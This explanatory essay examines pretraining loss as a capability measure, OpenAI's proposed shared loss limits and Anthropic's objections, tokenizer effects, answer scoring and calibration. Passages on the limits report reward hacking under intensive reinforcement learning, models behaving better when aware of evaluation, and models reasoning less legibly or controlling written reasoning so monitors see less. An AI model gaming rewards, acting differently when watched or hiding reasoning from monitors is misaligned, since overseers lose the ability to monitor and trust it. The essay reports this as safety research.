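| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. For scale, on Epoch AI's own version of the index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

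Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each used their own data and units, so their losses can't be compared with each other.

Faisal also quotes Kaplan's interpretation that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. GPT-4.5 and o3 fit this. A low loss usually means the base model is strong, and reinforcement learning can then add abilities that the loss doesn't reflect.

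The 2024 paper *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* tested only base models, partly because researchers commonly believed that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and that later training changes it little. The scores of o1 and o3 are hard to reconcile with that belief.

Measuring the loss again after post-training wouldn't fix the problem. Post-training doesn't train a model to predict ordinary text, so the model's loss on web pages could rise even as it gets better at solving problems.

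### How fast models improve at the same loss

A few pairs of models can't show how common this is. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the general trend in November 2026 from 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted the equation

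index score = constant + a × base model's loss + b × release date,

with the loss normalized to allow for different tokenizers. The fit accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). The estimate of b is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Two models with equally good base models but release dates 18 months apart would therefore differ by about 10 points.

The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over this period. Models with the same base loss improved by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%). That is about 42% of the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites for Epoch's overall frontier.

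The equation includes release date as well as loss, so its high R² doesn't mean that loss alone predicts capability. Release date is a proxy for everything else that improved over time, and the fit can't separate the effects of better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and training aimed at the benchmarks. With only 19 models, the estimate also depends on which ones are included. Ivanov reports that restricting the data to one developer could change it considerably, although 52% stayed within the error bars. Whether the result applies to the leading closed models is unknown.

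Ivanov measured loss on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all newer than any model's training data. The choice of mixture hardly changed the result. This partly answers the criticism that newer models may do well on code in OpenAI's figures simply because developers now train them on more of it. Ivanov was predicting a broad index rather than scores in one area, which may explain the difference from the 2024 finding that the text has to match the task. Each mixture also combined three datasets, and losses on single datasets agreed less closely.

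A high loss is even weaker evidence about capability than a low one. As Ivanov points out, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains it, but could still be extremely capable.

### How large the difference in loss has to be

The strong correlation from 2024 and the weak ones among similar models can both be right, because a correlation depends on how much the losses vary. The 2024 correlation was −0.93 with a typical error of 3.1 points, which implies that the scores predicted from loss had a standard deviation of about 7.8 points.

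Now suppose that another group of models follows the same line with the same errors, but that their losses vary only a tenth as much. The predicted scores then have a standard deviation of only 0.78 points, and the size of the correlation falls to

0.78 / √(0.78² + 3.1²) ≈ 0.24.

This is close to the values for the two programming benchmarks among the 85 tokenizers, even though the relation between loss and score hasn't changed. The calculation is only an illustration, because the benchmarks and models were different. But it shows that a weak correlation within a narrow group isn't enough to refute a strong one across a wide range. The format term weakens the link further when the models use different tokenizers.

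Under the same assumptions, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, a base model whose loss is one standard deviation lower than another's, measured across the 2024 sample, has the better average score about 96% of the time. If its loss is only a tenth of a standard deviation lower, it has the better average score about 57% of the time.

The tokenizer results are consistent with the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that the tokenizer hardly affects the relation between a model's losses on two texts. The loss on each text depends partly on how well the model predicts format and wording, which accuracy does not measure. One loss can therefore predict the other well even when neither predicts which model will answer more questions correctly.

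## Could rival laboratories share one limit on pretraining loss?

Pretraining loss is an imperfect guide to capability, but it can still serve as a warning, and OpenAI proposed using it that way in November 2026. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 and asked rival laboratories to agree on limits they would not cross until safety research had caught up. Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own loss curve and several objections. The laboratories can't simply adopt one of these numbers as a shared limit, because they measured their losses on different text and in different units.

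### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

OpenAI tests each base model on the same sample of the company's own code, which it keeps out of training. Its chart shows log-perplexity, which Raschka explains is the loss in nats per token. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives values of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for an unnamed newer model. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

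Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. One bit is 0.693 nats, so at those losses the next token of this code would be, on average, about as uncertain to the model as a coin toss. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November.

Pachocki also expects today's methods of auditing models to work less well as loss falls. The proposed response is a series of common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (the proposal is quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would stop at the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The window from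 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, and Pachocki does not specify the first limit.

According to 机器之心, Pachocki prefers loss to ordinary benchmarks because it reflects many abilities in one number and keeps falling after models have solved nearly every question on a benchmark. Laboratories can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it could warn of abilities that nobody has a test for yet.

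A limit could also be set on the amount of computation in a training run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 operations as their threshold for frontier models. But according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that. Kaplan agrees that pretraining loss now reflects capability much better than total training compute does.

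Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as follows:

- Losses are hard to compare across laboratories.
- A loss is detached from evaluations that someone could act on. A value of 0.70 doesn't tell a developer which safeguard to add.
- Loss leaves out advances made after pretraining.
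- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach.

The unknown floor on loss is the entropy of the test text, and it affects how much progress a given drop represents. Suppose the entropy of OpenAI's test code is 0.30 nats per token. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is then 0.61 above the floor and the newer model's loss of 0.76 is 0.46 above it, so the newer model has removed about a quarter of the avoidable loss. If the entropy is 0.60, the same drop removes almost half.

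### A sharp break in February 2026

On 24 November, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation organization METR, published an analysis of OpenAI's 13-model series. They fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives a range of about 4 to 10 times.

At the later rate, loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 in November. If the later rate continued from there, OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 in about six. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would take nearly three years. The fit leaves out the unreleased model, whose loss of 0.732 puts it about two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at the later rate.

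This is a short period to extrapolate from. GPT-4o and o1 have identical losses, which suggests that some of the models may share a base model. The series therefore probably contains fewer than 13 independent measurements.

Measures of finished models show no break of this size. 机器之心 reports that METR noted growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index had not sped up by a similar factor. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures, but the change came with the first reasoning models in 2024. Those models improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

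Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4 almost three years earlier. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning.

If pretraining had been contributing little, even a sevenfold acceleration would have a modest effect on the index. Suppose pretraining used to account for a tenth of the index's yearly growth. If that part became seven times as large and the rest stayed the same, the index would rise 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 times as fast, which would be hard to detect in nine months of noisy scores. If pretraining had accounted for half, the index would rise four times as fast, and the change would be obvious. The calculation assumes that equal drops in loss always add the same amount to the index, which may not be true.

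### Shorter tokens, lower losses

On the day of OpenAI's post, Davidmanheim objected that per-token losses would treat OpenAI and Anthropic unequally. Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word, so each token is easier to predict and has a lower loss. Anthropic's models would therefore appear closer to any fixed limit than they are.

Invented token lengths show how large the effect could be. Two laboratories each report 0.76 nats per token, or 1.10 bits per token:

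| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats per token) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Bytes per token | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Bits per byte | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Laboratory A's model predicts the text much better, although the two reported losses are equal. To match A's 0.25 bits per byte, B's model would have to reach a loss of 0.57 nats per token. A common limit of 0.70 nats per token would stop B at 0.31 bits per byte, long before it matched A, while A could continue to 0.23.

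Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since converting to bits per byte requires only the token and byte counts of the test text. Davidmanheim still objected that anyone proposing a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave the other side to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

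The same problem may affect OpenAI's own series. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this change, and it is unknown whether it does.

Larger vocabularies usually make tokens longer, which raises the loss per token. If GPT-4o's tokens were 5% longer than GPT-4's on this code and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.861 per GPT-4 token. GPT-4o would then have improved on GPT-4 by more than their nearly equal losses suggest.

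A tokenizer switch at GPT-4o can't explain a break that came almost two years later. A later switch to shorter tokens could contribute, but the tokens would have to be about 15% shorter to account for the whole fall from about 0.90 to 0.76.

### Could the code test create the trend?

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI itself admits the held-out sample is small.

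The choice of code as the test text could produce such an artifact. If OpenAI's recent corpora contain more code, or code more like the company's own, loss on this test would fall faster than loss on other text. This is plausible, since Tan and colleagues found that models that compress code unusually well don't tend to compress news unusually well.

The small sample is a less likely cause. Every model scores the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult sample shifts all the losses in the same direction. The sample would produce a break only if it happened to suit the newest models in particular.

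Ivanov's similar results for code and web text only partly answer the objection, because they concern the relation between loss and capability and don't show whether OpenAI's loss on prose also fell faster after February.

Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, on a different test, which makes a fault in OpenAI's sample less likely. Code could still have contributed, because Anthropic also tests on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports. OpenAI could settle the question by scoring the same 13 models on newly written prose. If the break also appeared there, a shift toward code in the training data could not be the main cause.

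### Anthropic's curve

机器之心 gives these values from the curve that Kaplan published:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

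Faisal reports that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because the data and units differ. If the losses were taken at face value, the first Claude, from 2023, would be far below the window that OpenAI's best models have yet to reach, which nobody believes.

Even the slopes are hard to compare directly, because a drop of 0.01 is a different amount of progress in each unit. Percentage changes avoid this problem because a constant conversion factor cancels. Anthropic's loss fell by 11% in the 15 months between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 10% in the next 22 months, and by another 10% in the seven months after Mythos Preview. The recent pace is two to three times the earlier one, a smaller increase than METR found for OpenAI. The last interval ends with an unreleased model, so the recent pace looks somewhat faster than it would if only released models were compared.

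In September, Anthropic's unreleased model was already well ahead of Opus 5.5. A limit that applied only at release would therefore not cover the unreleased models that a company uses in its own research. The Pachocki proposal limits development, so it would have to cover them.

### Anthropic's objections to a loss limit

Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that pretraining loss doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. For example, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

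A developer can also make a reported loss misleading at little commercial cost, as both Kaplan and Larsen and colleagues warn.

The third drawback is that laboratories would probably respond to a cap on pretraining by putting smaller base models through more intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments, programs that set tasks and reward the results. When a reward is badly designed, intensive training can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended goal.

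As evidence, Kaplan gives results from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, so the models with larger and stronger base models behaved better.

Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being evaluated and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison is also indirect, because it covers four different base models after post-training, while the worry is about giving a small base model much more reinforcement learning than it would otherwise get. Testing that would require several versions of one base model, each with a different amount of reinforcement learning.

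OpenAI, by contrast, is concerned because its researchers found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan accepts these findings and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But stronger pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring, and Kaplan judges it riskier to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. Neither laboratory has shown which effect is larger.

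Kaplan would therefore track several other measures alongside loss:

- a broad capability index for models after post-training
- tests of whether models can evade monitoring
- the degree to which AI speeds up AI research, and how much humans remain involved.

Anthropic had already published related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. Kaplan also supports a cooling-off period of some days before a laboratory uses a new internal model for capability research, to leave time for evaluations.

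These measures account for much of what loss leaves out, but they lack some of its advantages. A capability index is available only after post-training, and developers have to replace its benchmarks as models solve them. Kaplan's own comparison of companies also has a measurement problem, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

### Would a limit slow development?

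On 2 December, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assessed a simple version of the idea in which laboratories would train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Larsen and colleagues concluded that this would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI development.

Their main worry is what they call an overhang. Under a limit, researchers would keep finding better training methods that their company couldn't use in a new frontier model. Those methods could leak to a competitor or cause a sudden jump once the limit was lifted. For example, if research continued at OpenAI's recent pace through a six-month pause, the next model could lower the loss by about 0.08 in one step.

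Larsen and colleagues answer that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the harm from the later acceleration outweighs the benefit of the added time. Some limits might also last, or developers might lift them gradually. Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted progress in training methods.

Post-training is the other gap. They think current base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. If Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models also applied to the leading laboratories, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

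They are less worried about comparing laboratories, since they expect a reasonable third party could easily build a shared dataset. The unknown floor makes it hard to identify the right moment for a limit, but this doesn't trouble them because they believe there are already enough reasons to slow down.

Zach Stein-Perlman disagrees more fundamentally in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Stein-Perlman thinks limits should apply to AI research as a whole instead of to the capability of individual models, and prefers caps on computing power or delays before deployment.

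### What a comparable measurement would require

Mowshowitz suggests that figures needn't be comparable across companies at first, because the change within one family of models is more important. On this basis, laboratories could agree that none would go more than, say, 5% below its current best loss on its own test. They wouldn't have to share any text, but the limit would preserve the leader's advantage and allow different amounts of progress. If two laboratories both score 0.25 bits per byte, but the lowest achievable loss is 0.20 on one test and 0.10 on the other, a 5% reduction removes a quarter of the avoidable loss in the first case and only 8% in the second.

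A common limit needs a shared test set. Neither laboratory's own code is suitable, since it probably resembles that laboratory's training data more than its rival's. An outside group would have to collect new text and keep it secret so that it stayed out of every training corpus. The laboratories would also have to agree in advance how much of the text should be code, because changing that share can change which of two models has the lower loss.

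A secret set will eventually need replacing, and the new set would have a different entropy, so an unchanged limit would become stricter or looser by accident. The evaluator could prevent most of this by scoring a group of fixed reference models on both sets. If they averaged 0.26 bits per byte on the old text and 0.28 on the new, the limit would have to rise by about 8%. Individual models could still gain or lose from the change, depending on their training data.

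The unit should be bits per byte, with the same byte count for every model. The scoring procedure needs equally firm rules, because OpenAI's window from 0.68 to 0.70 is only about 3% wide. Estimating the sum over all tokenizations instead of scoring the canonical one lowered BLOOM's loss on C++ code by 1%, which is already a third of that width. Unequal context could have a similar effect. The rules would therefore have to fix:

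- how many bytes of context each model receives
- whether to score the canonical tokenization or estimate the full sum
- how to combine documents, preferably by dividing total bits by total bytes
- which checkpoint counts as the end of pretraining.

Someone outside the laboratories would have to run the test, since a company can't check its own model on text it isn't allowed to see. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki names no adjudicator, and say their support depends on a reasonable third party. The evaluator would also need enough access, including to unreleased models, to confirm that the tested model is the one the company actually uses.

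Both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a laboratory. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. But access alone doesn't let outsiders share what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers.

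Pachocki acknowledges that publishing loss figures also gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. An agreement could let the evaluator keep the exact loss confidential and publish only whether a model had crossed the limit. This would work only if the company could not redact that result.

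## Can the probabilities that two models give their answers be compared as confidence?

A loss is an average over a large test set, but many systems need a score for a single answer. Testing software picks the answer option with the highest probability. A service that runs two models may keep the cheaper model's answer if its probability is high enough. The service then treats the probability as confidence, meaning the chance that the answer is right. But the probability also depends on the answer's length, how many other ways it could be worded, and the model's post-training.

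### Short answers and long ones

Suppose a model's tokenizer splits answer X into three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, so X has a probability of 0.125. Answer Y is a single token with a probability of 0.2. A second model gives X and Y the same probabilities as the first model does, but its vocabulary contains X as a single token.

| | X in three tokens | X in one token | Y |
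|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| Code length (bits) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.32 |
| Bits per token | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.32 |

The summed log-likelihood is higher for Y in both models. The average per token is higher for X in the first model and for Y in the second, although each answer has the same probability in both models. In its review of evaluation software, *Beyond Metrics* (2024) points out that the per-token average depends on the tokenizer.

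The sum has a problem of its own. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so short answers tend to win even when they are worse. Researchers in machine translation ran into this years ago. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, explains that a more thorough search for the most probable translation makes the problem worse, because it finds more of the short sentences. Translation researchers tried three corrections, each with its own assumption:

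- Multiply the probability of the translation by the probability of its length, given the length of the source sentence. This assumes that the input predicts the right length, which is reasonable for translation but not for most questions.
- Divide the log-likelihood by the length. This assumes that a good answer's code length grows in proportion to its number of words or tokens.
- Add a fixed bonus for each word. This assumes that one bonus suits every sentence. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that it worked slightly better than division.

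*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) divided each candidate translation's log probability by an adjustable function of its length and penalized translations that left parts of the source untranslated. Together, these changes raised BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 30.3 to 31.4. The gain was smaller for models also trained with reinforcement learning. Length causes a related problem in the losses used to train models on preferences.

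Multiple-choice tests usually divide an answer's log-probability by its length in characters or bytes instead of tokens. If answer X has 12 characters and answer Y has 4, X takes 0.25 bits per character and Y takes 0.58, so X is chosen with either tokenizer. According to *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, scores per token and per character differ little when the answers are long or similar in length.

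Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of characters can still favour long answers with predictable endings. The word "Roosevelt" is almost certain after "Franklin Delano", so the full name can have a higher average than "Roosevelt" alone, though both name the same person.

The tokenizer can also affect an answer's total probability. Meister cites a 2025 experiment in which including a string in the vocabulary, rather than spelling it in two tokens, multiplied its probability by up to 17, or about 4 bits. A model may therefore give an option a higher probability partly because its vocabulary has a token for it, and dividing by the number of characters doesn't correct this.

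### Wordings that compete for probability

A correct answer can also score lower than a wrong one because a model spreads its probability over many ways of saying the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is correct but not an option, leaving little for "whirlpool bath". A more common word such as "puddle" can then score higher.

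Their correction compares each answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:":

score = log p(answer given question) − log p(answer given neutral prompt).

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral prompt, while "puddle" has 0.004 and 0.001. The question makes "whirlpool bath" 100 times as probable and "puddle" only 4 times as probable, so "whirlpool bath" has the higher corrected score.

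Holtzman and colleagues tested this on the largest GPT-3 model. The first column of results below comes from picking the most probable answer after the neutral prompt, without showing the model the question at all:

| Benchmark | No question | Sum | Average per token | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
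| ARC-Easy | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The same model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, ranges from 33% to 58% depending on which score is used. No score is best on all four benchmarks.

The correction assumes that an answer's probability without the question reflects only how common its wording is. The first column suggests when this holds. Random guessing would get 25% on OpenBookQA, but picking the most common wording gets only 10.6%, so the correct answers tend to have unusual wordings and the correction helps. On HellaSwag, where the model must find the right ending for a passage, it can get 43.5% from the endings alone, so subtracting their probabilities removes useful information.

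Published accuracies don't all come from the same scoring rule. OLMES reports that GPT-3's developers chose a rule for each task, while evaluations of the Llama models used scores per character. Some of the difference between two published results can therefore come from the scoring.

A test can avoid both problems by listing the options in the prompt and scoring only their letters, which are all equally long and have no competing wordings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) found that listing the options this way, with one solved example, put nearly all of the probability on them but didn't always raise accuracy. This fits Schaeffer and Koyejo's split of code length, in which a model can get better at answering in the right format without getting better at choosing.

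### How far scoring changes a ranking

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) ranked six Norwegian models that differed only in their training corpora, using two reasonable set-ups on the same benchmark. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.6, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models switched order. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 corpus came first in one ranking and last in the other.

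The set-ups differed in five ways, so length normalization can't explain the whole difference in their results. One set-up scored full answers without normalization. The other divided scores by the number of characters but scored only the answer letters, for which the division changes nothing.

Qian and colleagues also compared set-ups that differed in a single choice, judging each by whether its scores rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. For models with 2 billion parameters, dividing by characters was only slightly better than other normalizations, doing better in 55% of comparisons. Scoring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy made far more difference, doing better in 93%. A correction like Holtzman's did well at separating small models from chance (66% of comparisons) but badly for three larger models (17%). Normalization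 can therefore greatly change results on a single benchmark, as it did for GPT-3, but other choices often have a bigger effect on an overall ranking.

### Calibration

A score that picks the right option may still be a poor measure of confidence. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

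The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, define it by sorting answers into bins by confidence and comparing average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = the sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers an average confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 of them (75%) right. It gives another 40 answers an average confidence of 0.6 and gets 22 of them (55%) right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

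ECE depends on the number and placement of the bins, so figures from different papers aren't strictly comparable. It also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 58% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.58 has an ECE of zero, but no cutoff could pick out its mistakes. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

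Temperature scaling, the simplest way to improve calibration, divides a model's raw scores for the options (logits) by a number T before the softmax turns them into probabilities. With two options at 0.9 and 0.1, T = 2 changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. Developers choose the T that gives the best likelihood on labelled examples held out from training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling was often also the most effective method. It doesn't change the ranking of the options, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

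### The probability of a meaning

Before measuring calibration, we have to decide what the probability refers to. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the models could see the lettered options. They didn't expect good calibration without the list, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would then split the probability of a single answer.

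Suppose one model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" 45% of the time, "It's Paris" 45% and "Lyon" 10%. Another answers "Paris" 60% of the time and "Lyon" 40%. The second model gives the string "Paris" a higher probability, but the first is much more confident that the answer is Paris, at 90% against 60%.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a meaning by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping those that mean the same. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. With 50 samples, a true share of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06, so small differences between two models on one question could be due to chance. The method also requires 50 answers per question and a reliable way to group them. Nakkiran and colleagues often used another language model for the grouping.

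In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated over meanings when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Model size made little difference.

Calibration got worse when base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples, so the models were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted a calibration problem, because a model can't estimate how likely each final answer is before it has done the reasoning. The probability of the answer after a single written solution isn't much help as a measure of confidence either, since it depends on the steps that the model happened to write.

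### What post-training does to calibration

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback. It looked badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed a higher expected calibration error (ECE) after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that this damage to calibration occurs even when accuracy improves.

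Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining should remove calibration errors whenever the correction is easy to learn. Suppose a base model gives its top answers 70% probability on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by moving some probability from those answers to others. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction would lower its loss. But their claim that pretraining finds these corrections rests on partial proofs and experiments.

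Training for reward creates a different incentive. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance, and a right answer earns one point. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, while one that always answers A averages 0.60. The training therefore pushes the probability of A toward 1, although A's chance of being right is still 60%.

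The experimental results are mostly consistent with this account. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral 7B model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one Qwen model in three ways on the same data. The model's expected calibration error was 0.034 after fine-tuning on examples and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, and DPO gave a pattern similar to reinforcement learning. The training data covered the same tasks as the tests, so the good result for fine-tuning may not carry over to new tasks.

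Fine-tuning on examples can harm calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that found instruction tuning and synthetic training data to be the main causes of poor calibration. The conversation format also contributes, because post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from a user.

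### One cutoff, different error rates

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, show what this does to a fixed cutoff. They asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers that scored at least 0.95. The percentages below follow from their counts:

| Model | Kept, base | Wrong among kept, base | Kept, post-trained | Wrong among kept, post-trained |
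|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3.9% | 25% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 2.6% | 31% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% | 2.6% | 25% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 8% | 3.2% | 24% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13% | 3.7% | 40% | 23.5% |

A system that kept every answer with a probability above 0.95 would get 3% to 4% of them wrong with a base model and 10% to 26% wrong with a post-trained one. The error rate above this cutoff also varies among post-trained models, and Qwen3-8B's is more than twice Mistral-Nemo's.

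Huang and colleagues emphasize that the number of confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold. It rose partly because post-trained models have many more answers above the cutoff. The error rate among those answers rose about 3- to 10-fold.

ECE also rose, for example from 0.018 to 0.262 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. But the post-trained models were about 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate in this test, so the higher ECE reflects both lower accuracy and higher confidence.

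The score in this experiment is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it depends on the number of tokens in an answer as well as the answer's total probability. At the cutoff of 0.95, a one-token answer has a total probability of 0.95, while a five-token answer has 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Two models with different tokenizers can therefore give an answer the same total probability but scores on opposite sides of the cutoff.

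Huang and colleagues also tested how much of the effect comes from the chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's question. The base version of Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors. The post-trained version made 864 with the same plain prompt and 1,630 with its template. The changed weights alone account for about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B. The rest appears only when the model also gets its template. These counts don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the increase.

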